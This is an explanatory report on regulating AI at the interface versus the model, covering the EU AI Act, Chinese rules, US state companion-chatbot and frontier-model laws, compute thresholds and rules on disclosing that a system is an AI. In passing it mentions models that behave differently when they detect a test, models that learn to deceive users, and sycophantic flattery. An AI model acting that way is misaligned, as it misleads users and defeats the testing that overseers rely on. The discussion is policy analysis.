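# Regulating AI at the interface and at the model: what each can secure

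## Models, systems and interfaces, and where a legal duty can attach

Artificial intelligence (AI) regulation consists of the laws and official guidance that govern how companies build AI and offer it to others. For general-purpose AI, which can converse, write, translate and program, legal duties mainly concern either the service people use or the trained model underneath it. The company behind a chatbot may have to tell users that they are talking to a machine, or check their age. The model's developer may have to test it for dangerous abilities or guard it against theft. The AI laws of the European Union, US states and China combine these two kinds of duty in different proportions.

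In *Mapping AI Policy*, Curl and Rozenshtein (2026) report that US state legislators introduced over 1,200 AI bills in 2025, almost 150 of which became law. They criticize the media for calling all of these "AI legislation", although the bills address different harms and different companies. Telling the bills apart takes some knowledge of how a model becomes a service, because several companies may be involved, and a duty does little good if it falls on one that cannot carry it out.

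### From weights to a service

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and an architecture, which specifies how a computer combines those numbers with an input to calculate an output. To train the model, the developer runs large amounts of text through it while an optimisation procedure adjusts the weights until the model predicts text well. Further rounds of training shape how the model answers questions and which requests it refuses. After that the weights usually stay fixed, stored as files that do nothing until a computer runs them.

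To get a reply from a model, someone has to run its weights on suitable chips and surround them with ordinary software. This software usually adds a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that accompanies whatever the user types. For example, a bank's system prompt may restrict its assistant to questions about accounts. Filters screen the user's message before the model processes it, or the model's reply before the user sees it. A database may supply documents for the model to draw on. Tools connect the model to the outside world. When the model's output contains a request for a web search or a payment, the surrounding program carries it out and feeds back the result. An AI agent is a system of this kind run in a loop, so that it works through many steps with little supervision.

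The last piece is the interface, the channel through which people use or encounter the system. It can be an app, a website, a telephone line or the screen from which someone directs an agent. A developer can also sell other companies access to the model through an application programming interface (API) and let them build the interface. Their software then sends text to the model and receives the reply, while the weights stay on the developer's machines.

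In *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) propose that a component of the system belongs to the model if it consists of trained parameters, which in practice means weights. They also include the architecture, since weights are useless without it. Their test counts adapters as part of the model too, which are small sets of extra weights that a company trains and attaches to an otherwise unchanged model. It excludes the system prompt, the database and the "temperature" setting, which controls how random the choice of words is.

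Filters are harder to classify. A list of banned words is clearly not a model, but a filter can itself be a trained network. Sun and colleagues' test lets some filters count as part of a model, but their discussion of EU law treats filters as part of the system. Treating them as part of the system is more practical because a company can replace a filter without changing the main model's weights.

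Companies' own labels do not reliably distinguish models from systems. Developers often sell a "model" with filters and a system prompt attached. Sun and colleagues point out that OpenAI published a "model card" for GPT-3 and switched to "system cards" from GPT-4 onward, whereas Google's "model card" for Gemini 3 Pro also describes product-level safety filtering.

### Models, systems and roles in EU law

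The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, legally distinguishes AI models from AI systems. According to Recital 97, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, models are essential components of AI systems but become systems only when someone adds further components, "such as for example a user interface". Article 3 defines an AI system as a machine-based system that works with some degree of autonomy and infers from its inputs how to generate outputs, such as content or decisions, that can influence physical or virtual environments. It defines a general-purpose AI model as one that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and that companies can build into many different systems.

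Article 3 does not define a plain "AI model". When one company alters another's model, it is therefore unclear what has to change before the result counts as a new model with a new responsible company. Agents fit the existing categories fairly well. In its published answers to questions about the Act, the European Commission reasons that an agent will typically contain a general-purpose model and have some form of interface, so the rules for both models and systems apply.

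The Act assigns its duties by role. A provider develops an AI system or a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and places it on the market or puts the system into service under its own name, whether or not it charges. A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority, other than for personal, non-professional purposes. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) classify a company that offers a chatbot under its own brand as a provider, along with a public authority that builds a chatbot for its own use. Under the same guidelines, a media outlet whose editors use AI to help write articles is a deployer, but a company that commissions an advertisement and lets the agency decide whether and how to use AI is not a deployer. One firm can hold both roles, for instance by building an image generator and then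 publishing deep fakes made with it.

It is still unclear in some cases who counts as a provider. *Subject Roles in the EU AI Act* (2025) raises the question of how much control a client that outsources development must have over the work to be a provider.

The terms "operator" and "deployer" cause confusion because their meanings differ across borders. In the AI Act, "operator" covers providers, deployers, product manufacturers, importers, distributors and authorised representatives. In US state chatbot laws, it means the company that makes the chatbot available to users. Curl and Rozenshtein use "application deployers" for companies that turn models into products, but EU law would call most of those companies providers.

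### One model, four routes

Suppose a developer trains one capable general-purpose model and uses it in four ways. It runs its own chat app. It sells API access to other firms, which build their own apps. It publishes the weights for anyone to download, run and modify (open weights). It also uses the model inside the company, for example to write code or help with research. Each route starts with the same weights, but control over the weights and the rest of the system differs from one route to another.

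| Route | Who holds the weights | Who sets instructions, filters and tools | Who runs the interface |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own chat app | The developer | The developer | The developer |
| Other firms' apps, through the API | The developer | The app firm, on top of any limits the developer applies | The app firm |
| Downloadable weights | Anyone with a copy | Whoever runs the copy | Whoever runs the copy |
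| Internal use | The developer | The developer | The developer, for its own staff |

A developer that offers its own chat app is the provider of both the model and the system. Under recital 97, a model counts as placed on the market when its developer builds it into a system and makes that system available, so the duties for models apply in addition to those for systems.

When a firm builds an app on a developer's model through an API, the developer remains the provider of the model and the app firm becomes the provider of its own system. If a bank then uses the app to answer customers, the bank is a deployer, and three companies are involved in each answer. The app firm can rewrite its instructions to the model in an afternoon, but it can retrain the model only if the developer allows it.

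Once someone downloads a model, the developer plays no part in running that copy. Whoever holds it can remove the original instructions and filters or train the weights further. Recital 97 lists direct download as one way of placing a model on the market, so the developer can still owe duties for the model itself, but it has no means of monitoring or correcting how the copy is used.

A developer that uses its own model internally has no outside customers for that use and may have no interface beyond a programmer's terminal. The recital exempts the model from the model duties if the use is purely internal, is not essential to a product or service for others and does not affect people's rights. But it also provides that the most capable models should always be subject to the relevant obligations.

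### Two kinds of duty

An interface-level duty is a legal duty about how a company offers, presents or monitors a system in its channel, or about how people use it there. Article 50(1) of the AI Act is an example. Since 2 August 2026, providers of systems that interact directly with people have had to design them so that those people learn they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. (There is a further exception for some law enforcement systems.)

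A model-level duty concerns the model's capabilities, behaviour, testing or security, and it stays the same whether the public uses the model in a chat app or inside another firm's product. For example, Article 55(1)(b) of the EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, the EU's category for the most capable models, to assess and mitigate that risk.

Both approaches have an engineering rationale. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) contrasts the traditional safety engineer, who assesses a product in the setting where people will use it, with the developer of a frontier model, who examines general capabilities before anyone knows how the model will be used. Its example is a humanoid robot. Inspecting the robot alone would not show which safeguard matters, because that depends on where it is used. In a care home, it needs limits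 on the force it applies to frail people. In a factory, the important safeguard may be a way to switch off its autonomy before maintenance staff come near.

Curl and Rozenshtein see a similar trade-off in law. A regulator of applications knows how a product will be used and can demand, for example, a maximum error rate for a medical tool. Regulating models makes it possible to have a flaw corrected before hundreds of applications inherit it, but "safe enough" is much harder to define for a product with no fixed purpose.

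A legal duty can apply at one level while engineers do the work of meeting it at another. The European Commission accepts that Article 50 does not explicitly apply to general-purpose models, yet its guidelines allow a provider that owns both model and system to build the disclosure into the model, and encourage other model developers to help in the same way. Measures outside the model can also help meet a model-level duty. According to Sun and colleagues, the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models lists input and output filters and staged API access among the suitable ways to mitigate a model's systemic risks, and all of these operate outside the weights.

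### When a rule about a conversation reaches the model

An operator's legal duties can extend to whether its chatbot flatters users. In October 2026 New York's governor signed a law on how chatbots may behave towards minors, as Levy (2026) reports in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) prohibits operators from offering minors certain features, including outputs that "engage in flattery or sycophancy with the user". Its definitions cover companion chatbots, which sustain a human-like relationship with the user, and other generative AI systems that give ongoing, adaptive replies in ordinary language.

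This looks like an interface-level duty, because it binds the company that provides the chatbot and concerns what appears in a conversation. But sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users or agree with them at the expense of accuracy or their interests, can result from training, in which case it is in the model's weights. An operator that rents its model through an API can instruct it not to flatter, or add a filter that catches fawning replies. If those measures fall short, the operator can only switch models or persuade the developer to retrain this one. A developer that runs its own app can retrain the model itself. Two companies whose chatbots look alike to a child therefore have to do quite different things to comply with the same provision.

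Courts and regulators have already had to decide whether a problem lies in the model or in the product built on it. Sun and colleagues describe the case of AlienChat, a Chinese companion app built on another company's model. In September 2025 a Shanghai court convicted its two developers of producing obscene materials for profit. They had argued that the capacity for sexual content was inherent in the model, but the court held them responsible because of what they had added, including altered system prompts and the configuration of safety constraints.

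Changes to a service can leave the weights of the underlying model unchanged. In 2023, Italy's data protection authority restricted ChatGPT, a service, but one of its main objections concerned personal data used to train the model behind it. OpenAI restored the service after adding disclosures and user rights, but did not publicly clarify whether it had removed or isolated the data used in earlier training.

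### Eight safety properties

A company can comply fully with a duty without achieving the duty's purpose, for example when users don't read a notice that appears on every screen. It therefore helps to state the intended results separately as safety properties, which are checkable statements about what a system or its operator will or will not do. The eight properties below leave out other aims of AI law, such as privacy and fair hiring.

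1. Users know it is an AI. The test is what people believe during the conversation, which may differ from what the screen displayed.
2. Users can stop or leave. For a chatbot this means ending the conversation without pressure to stay. For an agent it means halting a task before the next payment or deleted file.
3. The service does not exploit vulnerable users, among them children and people in distress.
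4. Harmful use can be traced. Someone with proper authority can follow a fraudulent message or a damaging action back to the account and system that produced it.
5. Dangerous capabilities are absent or withheld. Either the model cannot give substantial help with, for example, a biological weapon, or safeguards keep that help from those who would use it.
6. The model behaves as well unobserved as observed. If a model can distinguish a test from ordinary use, good results in the test may reveal little about its conduct elsewhere.
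7. The weights are secure. A thief with a copy could run the model without any of the developer's filters or monitoring.
8. Serious failures reach the authorities. The AI Act's definition of a "serious incident" gives an idea of the scale: it includes deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, and serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure.

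## Which systems and companies the laws cover

A law's trigger is the set of conditions that bring a system or company under it. Triggers in interface laws mostly depend on the kind of conversation a system offers, while those in model laws mostly depend on how much computation went into training, sometimes combined with the developer's revenue.

### Triggers based on the conversation

Article 50(1) of the EU's AI Act has one of the broadest triggers. Guidelines from the European Commission break it into four conditions: the product must be an AI system, the provider must intend it to interact with someone, the interaction must be direct, and it must be with a natural person. An automatic out-of-office email fails the first condition because it follows a fixed rule. A face-recognition gate fails the second because it only collects data. An AI tool that helps a customer-service worker write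 replies fails the third because the customer deals with the worker. A program that calls another program fails the fourth if none of the output is meant for a person. Even if its staff can intervene, a company must disclose AI-written answers unless a person has properly reviewed and sent them.

One prompt with one reply counts as interaction, so the duty in Article 50 covers coding agents as well as companions and telephone hotlines. It does not cover spam filters, translation tools or code auto-completion. A provider based abroad has to comply if people use its system's output in the EU, though incidental or unforeseeable use is not normally enough. Open-source systems are not exempt from Article 50, but a developer that publishes only an open-source component, such as a model, has no obligations under it.

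China's newest rules, which took effect on 15 July 2026, apply much more narrowly. According to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), they cover services that simulate a person's personality, thinking and way of communicating in order to provide ongoing emotional interaction. Customer service, question answering, work assistants, education and scientific research are exempt unless they involve such interaction. Exempt services still have to comply with China's 2023 regulation on generative AI, which covers all generative AI services offered to the public.

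The Chinese rules also bind app stores, which must check that a companion app has completed its safety assessment before they list it. The assessment is due before launch and again when the service reaches 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users. The 2023 regulation expressly covers foreign providers, but the new rules do not mention them, and Latham & Watkins thinks the new rules are unlikely to apply to offshore companies.

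*What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) counted twelve US states with companion chatbot laws by September 2026. Most of the laws cover only human-like bots that keep up a relationship over several conversations. California's SB 243, one of these laws, defines a companion chatbot as a system with adaptive, human-like responses that is "capable of meeting a user's social needs". This wording doesn't depend on the company's intentions, so an assistant that remembers earlier chats and responds warmly might qualify even if nobody advertised it as a friend. SB 243 exempts bots used only for purposes such as customer service, productivity or technical help, but people rarely use a general-purpose assistant only for those.

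The laws in Colorado, Connecticut, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska cover any bot that "simulates human conversation and interaction" by text, audio or video, regardless of its relationship with the user. All the state laws except Hawaii's make exceptions for bots used for business purposes, such as a bank's help window, or for narrow functions, such as a feature of a video game. The broader wording therefore matters most for general-purpose assistants, which have no single business purpose and are not obviously companions.

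### Triggers based on training compute

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that computers carry out to train a model. A common estimate is six operations per weight for every token of training text (a token is a word or part of a word). For a model with 200 billion weights and 10 trillion tokens of text, this gives

6 × (2 × 10^11) × 10^13 = 1.2 × 10^25 operations.

Such a model would be just above the EU's threshold of 10^25 and at about an eighth of California's, which is 10^26.

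EU law presumes that a general-purpose model above 10^25 operations has systemic risk. The provider can try to rebut this, and the Commission can also designate a model below that threshold. Both rules apply only to models that the provider has placed on the market. The amended text of the Act in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) defines this as first making the model available in the EU, which means supplying it for distribution or use in the course of a commercial activity, free or paid. The Act does not apply to research, testing or development before that point, except for tests in real-world conditions.

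California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers any company that has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations, even if the model has not been released. Such a company is a "frontier developer" under the law. It is a "large frontier developer", with further duties, if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

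The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 used a different test of size. It covered only developers that had spent more than $100 million on compute. Amendments in March 2026 brought the law close to California's. From 1 January 2027, it will apply to developers that have both a model above 10^26 operations and revenue above $500 million.

South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect on 22 January 2026, has both kinds of trigger. A business that offers a product or service based on generative AI must tell users so in advance, regardless of the model's size. Separate safety duties apply to systems trained with at least 10^26 operations of compute that also meet criteria in the government's implementing decree. These criteria concern how advanced the technology is and how seriously it could affect people's lives, safety or rights.

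### Three systems under the same laws

A hypothetical company with several billion dollars in annual revenue has trained a model using 3 × 10^26 operations and runs a general-purpose assistant on it. A start-up rents the same model through the company's API for a role-play app, in which users talk to invented characters. The company also has a newer, larger model that only its own staff use, to write code and run experiments.

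Most of these laws cover the assistant or the model inside it. In the EU, Article 50(1) applies because the assistant interacts directly with people, and the model duties apply too. The developer is above both of California's thresholds and will be above New York's from January. If it offers the assistant in South Korea, it must notify users there and may also have to meet the safety duties.

The companion laws are harder to apply to an assistant. In the five states with broad wording, they will probably cover one that simulates human conversation once they take effect in 2027. In California, the developer could dispute whether its product can sustain a relationship with anyone. In China, the July 2026 rules would not cover a similar assistant while it only answered questions and helped with work, but the company would need a safety assessment before adding a companion character to it.

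The role-play app most clearly meets all the conversation-based triggers, and the start-up is the company they bind. The model duties stay with the developer because the start-up has trained no frontier model, though fine-tuning could complicate this. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines for general-purpose models, a firm that modifies another company's model normally becomes the provider of a new one only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. Here that would be 10^26 operations, far more than a start-up could afford. California adds fine-tuning compute to the original training compute, and it is less clear there whether a firm that fine-tunes another company's frontier model has trained one itself.

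The internal model is outside the companion laws. Latham & Watkins expects internal services to fall outside China's rules too, because those rules cover only services for the public. SB 53 applies to the model's developer from the start of training. Whether the EU's duties on models apply depends on how the authorities read recital 97, which exempts purely internal use but makes an exception for the most capable models.

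Article 50(1) may apply to the internal model's chat window more easily than the EU's model duties apply to the model itself. Under the Act, a company puts a *system* into service when it supplies it for its own use, but a *model* has to be placed on the market for the model duties to apply. An in-house chat tool could therefore need a disclosure even if no duties applied to the model inside it. The exception for obvious cases would usually cover engineers who know what they are using, and systems built and used solely for scientific research are exempt.

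### Enforcers, penalties and dates

| Jurisdiction and law | Trigger | Who is bound | Enforcer | Maximum penalty | In force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, AI Act, Article 50(1) | Direct interaction with natural persons | Provider of the system | National market surveillance authorities; the Commission's AI Office if one company provides both model and system | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (lower for small firms) | 2 August 2026 |
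| EU, AI Act, models with systemic risk | Presumed above 10^25 operations; placed on the market | Provider of the model | European Commission, through the AI Office | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | Duties 2 August 2025; fines 2 August 2026 |
| China, measures on human-like interaction services | Ongoing emotional interaction, offered to the public | Service provider; app stores | Cyberspace Administration and other ministries | RMB 200,000 (about $30,000); suspension of the service | 15 July 2026 |
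| California, SB 243 | Capable of meeting a user's social needs | Operator | Injured users, through the courts | Actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater | 1 January 2026 |
| New York, companion law (Article 47) | Simulates a sustained human relationship | Operator | Attorney general | $15,000 per day | 5 November 2025 |
| Colorado, Connecticut, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska | Simulates human conversation | Company offering the bot | Mainly attorneys general | Differs by state | During 2027; Idaho and Nebraska 1 July |
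| California, SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations | Frontier developer; further duties above $500 million revenue | Attorney general | $1 million per violation, for large developers | 1 January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | More than 10^26 operations and revenue above $500 million | Large frontier developer | Attorney general; a new office in the Department of Financial Services oversees the law | $1 million; $3 million for repeat violations | 1 January 2027 |
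| South Korea, AI Basic Act | Generative or high-impact AI; safety duties from 10^26 operations | AI businesses | Ministry of Science and ICT | KRW 30 million (about $20,000) | 22 January 2026; grace period of at least a year for fines |

The EU's fines are the only ones in the table that grow with the size of the company, because of their percentage cap. A developer with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined €300 million. For small and medium-sized firms, the lower of the two limits applies, so a role-play start-up with a turnover of €2 million could be fined at most €60,000. The same ceiling of €15 million or 3% applies to breaches of the general-purpose model duties, according to *AI Act update enforcement begins as the Digital Omnibus reshapes the timeline*, by the Luxembourg business federation FEDIL. The July 2026 amendment gave some providers until 2 December to meet the separate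 duty to mark AI-generated content, but companies got no extra time to add the Article 50(1) disclosure to existing systems.

Elsewhere the fines are small for a large developer. One violation of SB 53 costs at most 0.2% of annual revenue, even for a company just above the $500 million revenue threshold. In China the top fine applies only when a violation endangers people's life or health and causes harm. An order to stop registering new users or to close the service would be a greater threat to a big company than the fine.

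Private lawsuits are a less predictable risk. Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026) warns of class actions under the new chatbot laws, some of which let individuals sue for fixed sums. Oregon's law, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, sets damages of $1,000 per violation. If a court found one violation for each of 50,000 users, damages would total $50 million, far more than California's attorney general could obtain for a single breach of SB 53.

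### Regulating the company instead

Some critics of both kinds of trigger would rather base the rules on the company. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025), a Carnegie Endowment paper, proposes applying rules for the most advanced AI to the large firms that develop it, whichever models they train. Its sample trigger is spending more than $1 billion on research and development of broadly capable AI, either in the previous calendar year or planned for the current one.

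They mainly object to compute thresholds because training compute is becoming a worse guide to what a model can do. In September 2024 California's governor vetoed SB 1047, an earlier bill with a threshold of 10^26 operations. That month OpenAI released the first version of o1, a model trained to reason before it answers. Its performance improved as it used more computation while answering, and a training threshold doesn't count that computation. A much smaller version, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at mathematics and coding, although it would almost certainly have fallen below the bill's threshold.

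Compute is also hard to count. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether the total should include failed training runs or the computation used to generate artificial training data. If a model keeps learning after release, running it might count as training too. States could answer these questions differently, and a company near the threshold would have an incentive to choose the counting method that kept it below. SB 53 settles part of this by counting fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, but it leaves out the computation a model uses to answer.

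A law could instead cover models that have dangerous abilities, but Ball and Ramakrishnan object that developers would then have a reason not to look for those abilities. They also object to regulating uses. If a model learns in training to deceive people, its users can't reasonably be expected to detect this, and they may be the victims. Regulating uses can also burden far more companies. Their example is HB 1709, a 2025 Texas bill that would have required risk plans and impact assessments for AI with a material effect on decisions such as hiring. They argue that, under its wording, a small business might have needed an assessment just to advertise a job on social media, because an algorithm determines who sees the advertisement.

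Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that many of the risks arise from how a company behaves. A thief might steal an unpublished training method, or an employee might sabotage the safety systems. A company might trade on financial markets using a powerful internal model together with other models that are harmless on their own. Rules that apply only to a particular model can miss these risks. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI developers to banks, which US law regulates largely as institutions because a failure in a bank's processes can make a safe product risky overnight. Medicines, by contrast, rarely become more dangerous after they leave the factory, so regulators can approve them one product at a time.

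A company-based law would also avoid the question of when an altered model becomes a new one. The developer could report at regular intervals on major new capabilities it has found in any of its models.

Ball and Ramakrishnan consider two objections. The first is that a developer might split its spending among subsidiaries to stay below the limit. They reply that courts and regulators already deal with such tricks in banking and labour law, and that evasion would be easy to notice in an industry with so few leading firms. The second, which worries them more, is that dangerous abilities may spread to models well behind the frontier, made by companies too small or too numerous for such a law. They answer that the leading firms would still need special rules, but admit they have no very good answer for the rest.

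A spending trigger would not cover the role-play start-up, or someone who has downloaded a capable model and removed its safeguards. Spending is also an imperfect guide to danger, since an efficient laboratory could build a leading model for less than the limit. Ball and Ramakrishnan don't propose relying on company-based rules alone. They regard a mixture as a sensible intermediate step, in which a compute threshold decides which companies the law covers and the duties extend to the company's conduct as a whole. SB 53, which California adopted less than three months after their paper, comes close to this.

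The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the US Congress, goes further. It would set duties in tiers based on developer size, as Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports. According to a summary by the legislative tracker BillTrack50, a company's place in the top tier depends on its revenue and development spending, and licensed independent organisations would continually assess companies in that tier.

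### Federal pre-emption of state law

The same bill would override, or pre-empt, some state laws. Congress can do this by statute but has not yet done so for AI. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), the main attempts so far have been an executive order, a White House framework and a proposed agency statement.

President Trump signed the order on 11 December 2025. It directed the attorney general to set up a task force with the "sole responsibility" of challenging state AI laws, and it withheld some federal broadband money from states with "onerous" ones. It also called for a federal bill that would pre-empt state laws but exempt those on child safety. That exemption does not apply to the task force's lawsuits. In March 2026 the White House recommended a "minimally burdensome national standard".

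On 1 July the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, sought comments on a statement that federal rules already override a law like Colorado's AI Act where the two conflict. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, replied that the FTC has no authority to override state law. No court settled the matter in Colorado's case. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department both sued over the Act, but in May the state replaced it with a version based on notices. Colorado's chatbot law is a separate statute.

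In Congress, the sponsors of the FRONTIER Act began with a broader draft in June, which Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes. They introduced the bill on 23 July, and the House referred it to two committees, as LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) records. Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). Any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends in January will lapse, and its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

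The bill would restrict state rules for frontier models much more than state child-safety and chatbot rules. According to Broadband Breakfast, it would bar states from imposing new substantive obligations on AI developers in risk transparency, outside auditing and incident reporting. Risk transparency and incident reporting are central to both SB 53 and the RAISE Act. States would keep their protections for minors, rules for deployers and users, and generally applicable laws.

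This division is less clear when one company both develops a model and runs the chatbot. From July 2027, SB 243 will require operators to report each year how often they referred users to crisis services. A developer with its own chat app might argue that this is incident reporting by a developer, and the state would answer that the rule applies to the company as an operator. The outcome would depend on how broadly courts read "developer".

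The bill may also change before anyone has to decide this. On 19 November Lori Trahan, its leading Democratic sponsor, called for "floor preemption", under which the federal law would override weaker state laws but leave more protective ones in force. That approach becomes more likely when Democrats take control of the House in January. California and New York might then be able to keep their frontier laws, but someone would have to decide whether the state or federal law is more protective. That could be difficult if, say, the federal law had stricter audits and a state had stricter deadlines for reporting incidents.

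## Telling people that they are dealing with an AI

Most chatbot laws require someone to tell users that they are dealing with an AI. Companies can comply cheaply, and the duty directly concerns the first of the eight safety properties, that users know it is an AI. The laws differ on who must tell users, how often, and whether anyone must tell them when it is already obvious.

### The EU's duty

Article 50(1) of the AI Act binds the provider of the system. If a shop puts another firm's chatbot on its website, the firm that built the chatbot must make sure shoppers know they are dealing with an AI. The European Commission's guidelines of 20 July 2026 are the most detailed account so far of what this duty involves, but they are not binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

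People must be told that they are dealing with an AI no later than their first interaction, and at least once at the start of each session. The notice must be easy to see and to tell apart from its surroundings. It must also meet EU accessibility rules and, where children may use the system, be simple enough for them to understand.

The provider can choose the technique. A chatbot can introduce itself as an AI in its first message, a telephone line can open with a spoken statement, and an agent can put a label at the top of its emails. The guidelines reject several easier options. A sentence in the terms and conditions or a special tone at the start of a call isn't enough. Calling the system an "assistant" is too vague. A banner announcing that services on a website use AI doesn't identify which ones. The statement "this system uses LLMs" is also inadequate because it names a technology without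 explaining what that means for the user.

In most cases, one prominent notice is enough. The Commission expects periodic reminders in riskier settings, such as companion apps, financial or health advice, and services likely to reach children or people in distress. It sets no interval for these reminders and warns that people stop noticing messages they see too often. In every setting, the system must identify itself as an AI when someone asks what it is, or when the conversation suggests that the person is confused about it.

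### When it is obvious

A provider does not have to disclose what would be obvious to a person who is "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect". This standard comes from EU consumer law. To apply it, the provider works out who is likely to use the system, including people it did not intend to reach, then considers what an average member of that audience would realise.

The Commission interprets the exception as covering only cases where there is almost no doubt that people are dealing with an AI. General awareness that chatbots exist is not enough, because people may still fail to recognise one. A coding assistant sold only to professional developers and a computer-controlled character in a single-player video game both qualify. A helpdesk chatbot and a robotic pet that closely resembles a real animal do not.

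Under the guidelines, a developer would find it hard to rely on the exception for its own chat app. Nearly everyone who opens a famous AI app knows what it is, but the general public can use it, including children and people with cognitive disabilities. The developer loses little by adding a label, so the strict reading is easy to defend here even if the label informs few people.

The law enforcement exception lets police use an undercover AI agent if a law authorises it and provides safeguards. An AI hotline for the public to report crimes must still identify itself as an AI.

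### Agents and the people they act for

AI agents raise a harder problem because they contact people who never chose to use them. Under paragraph 31 of the guidelines, an agent that phones a restaurant to book a table, for example, should tell the person who answers that it is an AI and who it is calling for. It should also identify itself to its user at each new interaction and at key steps, such as when it needs authorisation.

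An agent that queries an airline's booking software doesn't have to disclose that it is an AI, since exchanges between machines are exempt. But the provider often can't predict whether a person will read a particular message, such as one sent to a company's general email address. In that case, the Commission wants the agent designed and instructed to disclose that it is an AI wherever it is reasonably likely to interact with a person.

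Naming the person behind an agent could help to trace harmful use (the fourth safety property), but only if the name is true. A fraudster's agent can claim to act for anybody. The guidelines suggest that agents identify themselves in a verifiable way where feasible, and mention the EU's digital identity wallets as a place to store proof of an agent's identity and authority. Such verification would help an investigator much more than an unverified statement in an email.

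### Who is responsible when the model belongs to someone else

Article 50 does not apply to general-purpose models as such, so a developer that only sells API access has no duty under it to train the model to disclose that it is an AI. The Commission adds that, for models with systemic risk, such training may count towards the separate duty to mitigate that risk. The firm that builds an app on the API must ensure disclosure, regardless of how the model behaves by default.

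The Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (2026) makes a similar choice. Its definition of an AI companion excludes companies that supply a model or system to others, to the extent that they do not solely determine how it reaches users. In both places the duty rests with the company that controls the interface, which may have much less control over what the model replies when a user asks whether it is human.

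### Reminders every one, two or three hours

US states have been more specific than the EU about how often users must be told they are dealing with an AI. The New York State Senate's *Notifications* (2025) requires operators of AI companions to tell users at the start of an interaction that they are not communicating with a human, and to repeat this at least every three hours if the interaction continues. The opening notice need not appear more than once a day. Users of all ages must receive these notices (Morrison Foerster, *New York and California Enact Landmark AI Companion Laws*).

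The Washington State Legislature's *An Act Relating to regulation of artificial intelligence companion chatbots* (2026) also sets a three-hour interval for users in general, but shortens it to one hour if the operator knows that the user is a minor or if the chatbot is directed to minors. Connecticut's intervals are the same, and Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 5 in Five* reports that Georgia's are too. However, Connecticut requires the notice only if the companion would lead a reasonable person to believe it was human, and the intervals don't apply if the operator keeps a written notice on the screen throughout the conversation.

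The general disclosure duty in California's SB 243 depends on what a reasonable person would believe, according to Morgan Lewis' *Washington and Oregon Regulate AI Companions* (2026). Known minors must receive the disclosure in any case, along with a recommendation every three hours to take a break.

In China, Article 18 of the Cyberspace Administration of China's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), the July measures in Japanese translation, requires providers to tell users that they are interacting with an AI. It also requires a reminder after every two hours of continuous use, but this reminder is about watching the time, not about dealing with an AI. When a provider notices signs of excessive dependence or addiction, it must also remind the user prominently, for example with a pop-up window, that the content comes from an AI.

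| Place | Condition | Identity notice | Repetition |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Not obvious that it is an AI | By the first interaction | No fixed interval; reminders in riskier settings |
| New York | None | At the start; once a day is enough | Every three hours |
| Washington, from January 2027 | None | At the start | Every three hours; hourly for known minors and child-directed bots |
| Connecticut, from January 2027 | A reasonable person would think it human | At first use in 24 hours, or permanently on screen | Every three hours for adults, hourly for minors, unless permanently on screen |
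| California | A reasonable person would be misled, or the user is a known minor | Yes | Every three hours for known minors, with advice to take a break |
| China | None | Yes | When signs of dependence appear; every two hours for time spent only |

These rules can require different numbers of notices for the same person. Suppose an adult uses a companion app for twenty minutes, six times a day. In New York one notice a day is enough. In Washington the operator must give one at the start of each interaction, so probably six. If a sixteen-year-old talks to the companion for six and a half hours without a break, a Washington operator that knows the user's age must give seven notices, counting the first. An operator that doesn't know the age needs to give only three, unless the product is aimed at minors. Washington's act does not define how long a pause must be to end a continuous interaction,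 so operators will have to decide.

The reminder intervals in Connecticut's act do not depend on whether the operator knows the user's age. An operator that is unsure could give everyone hourly reminders, but a permanent label would be simpler. A voice service without a screen can't display a label, so the spoken reminders will mostly affect the products that sound most human.

### A label, a mark or an answer

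A company can use the interface, the content, or the model's own replies to tell people that something comes from an AI. *Disclosure by Design* (Gausen, Wallbridge and colleagues, 2026) compares these approaches. Several of its authors work at the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems.

A label on the screen costs almost nothing to add and reaches people who would never think to ask whether they are talking to an AI. But whoever builds the interface can leave it out, by accident or on purpose. A firm may label the chatbot on its website and forget to label the same chatbot on its phone line. A scammer who builds a chatbot to impersonate a bank has no reason to add a label. Users can also overlook a label, and the study found that two major services, Claude and Character.AI, displayed theirs in small print.

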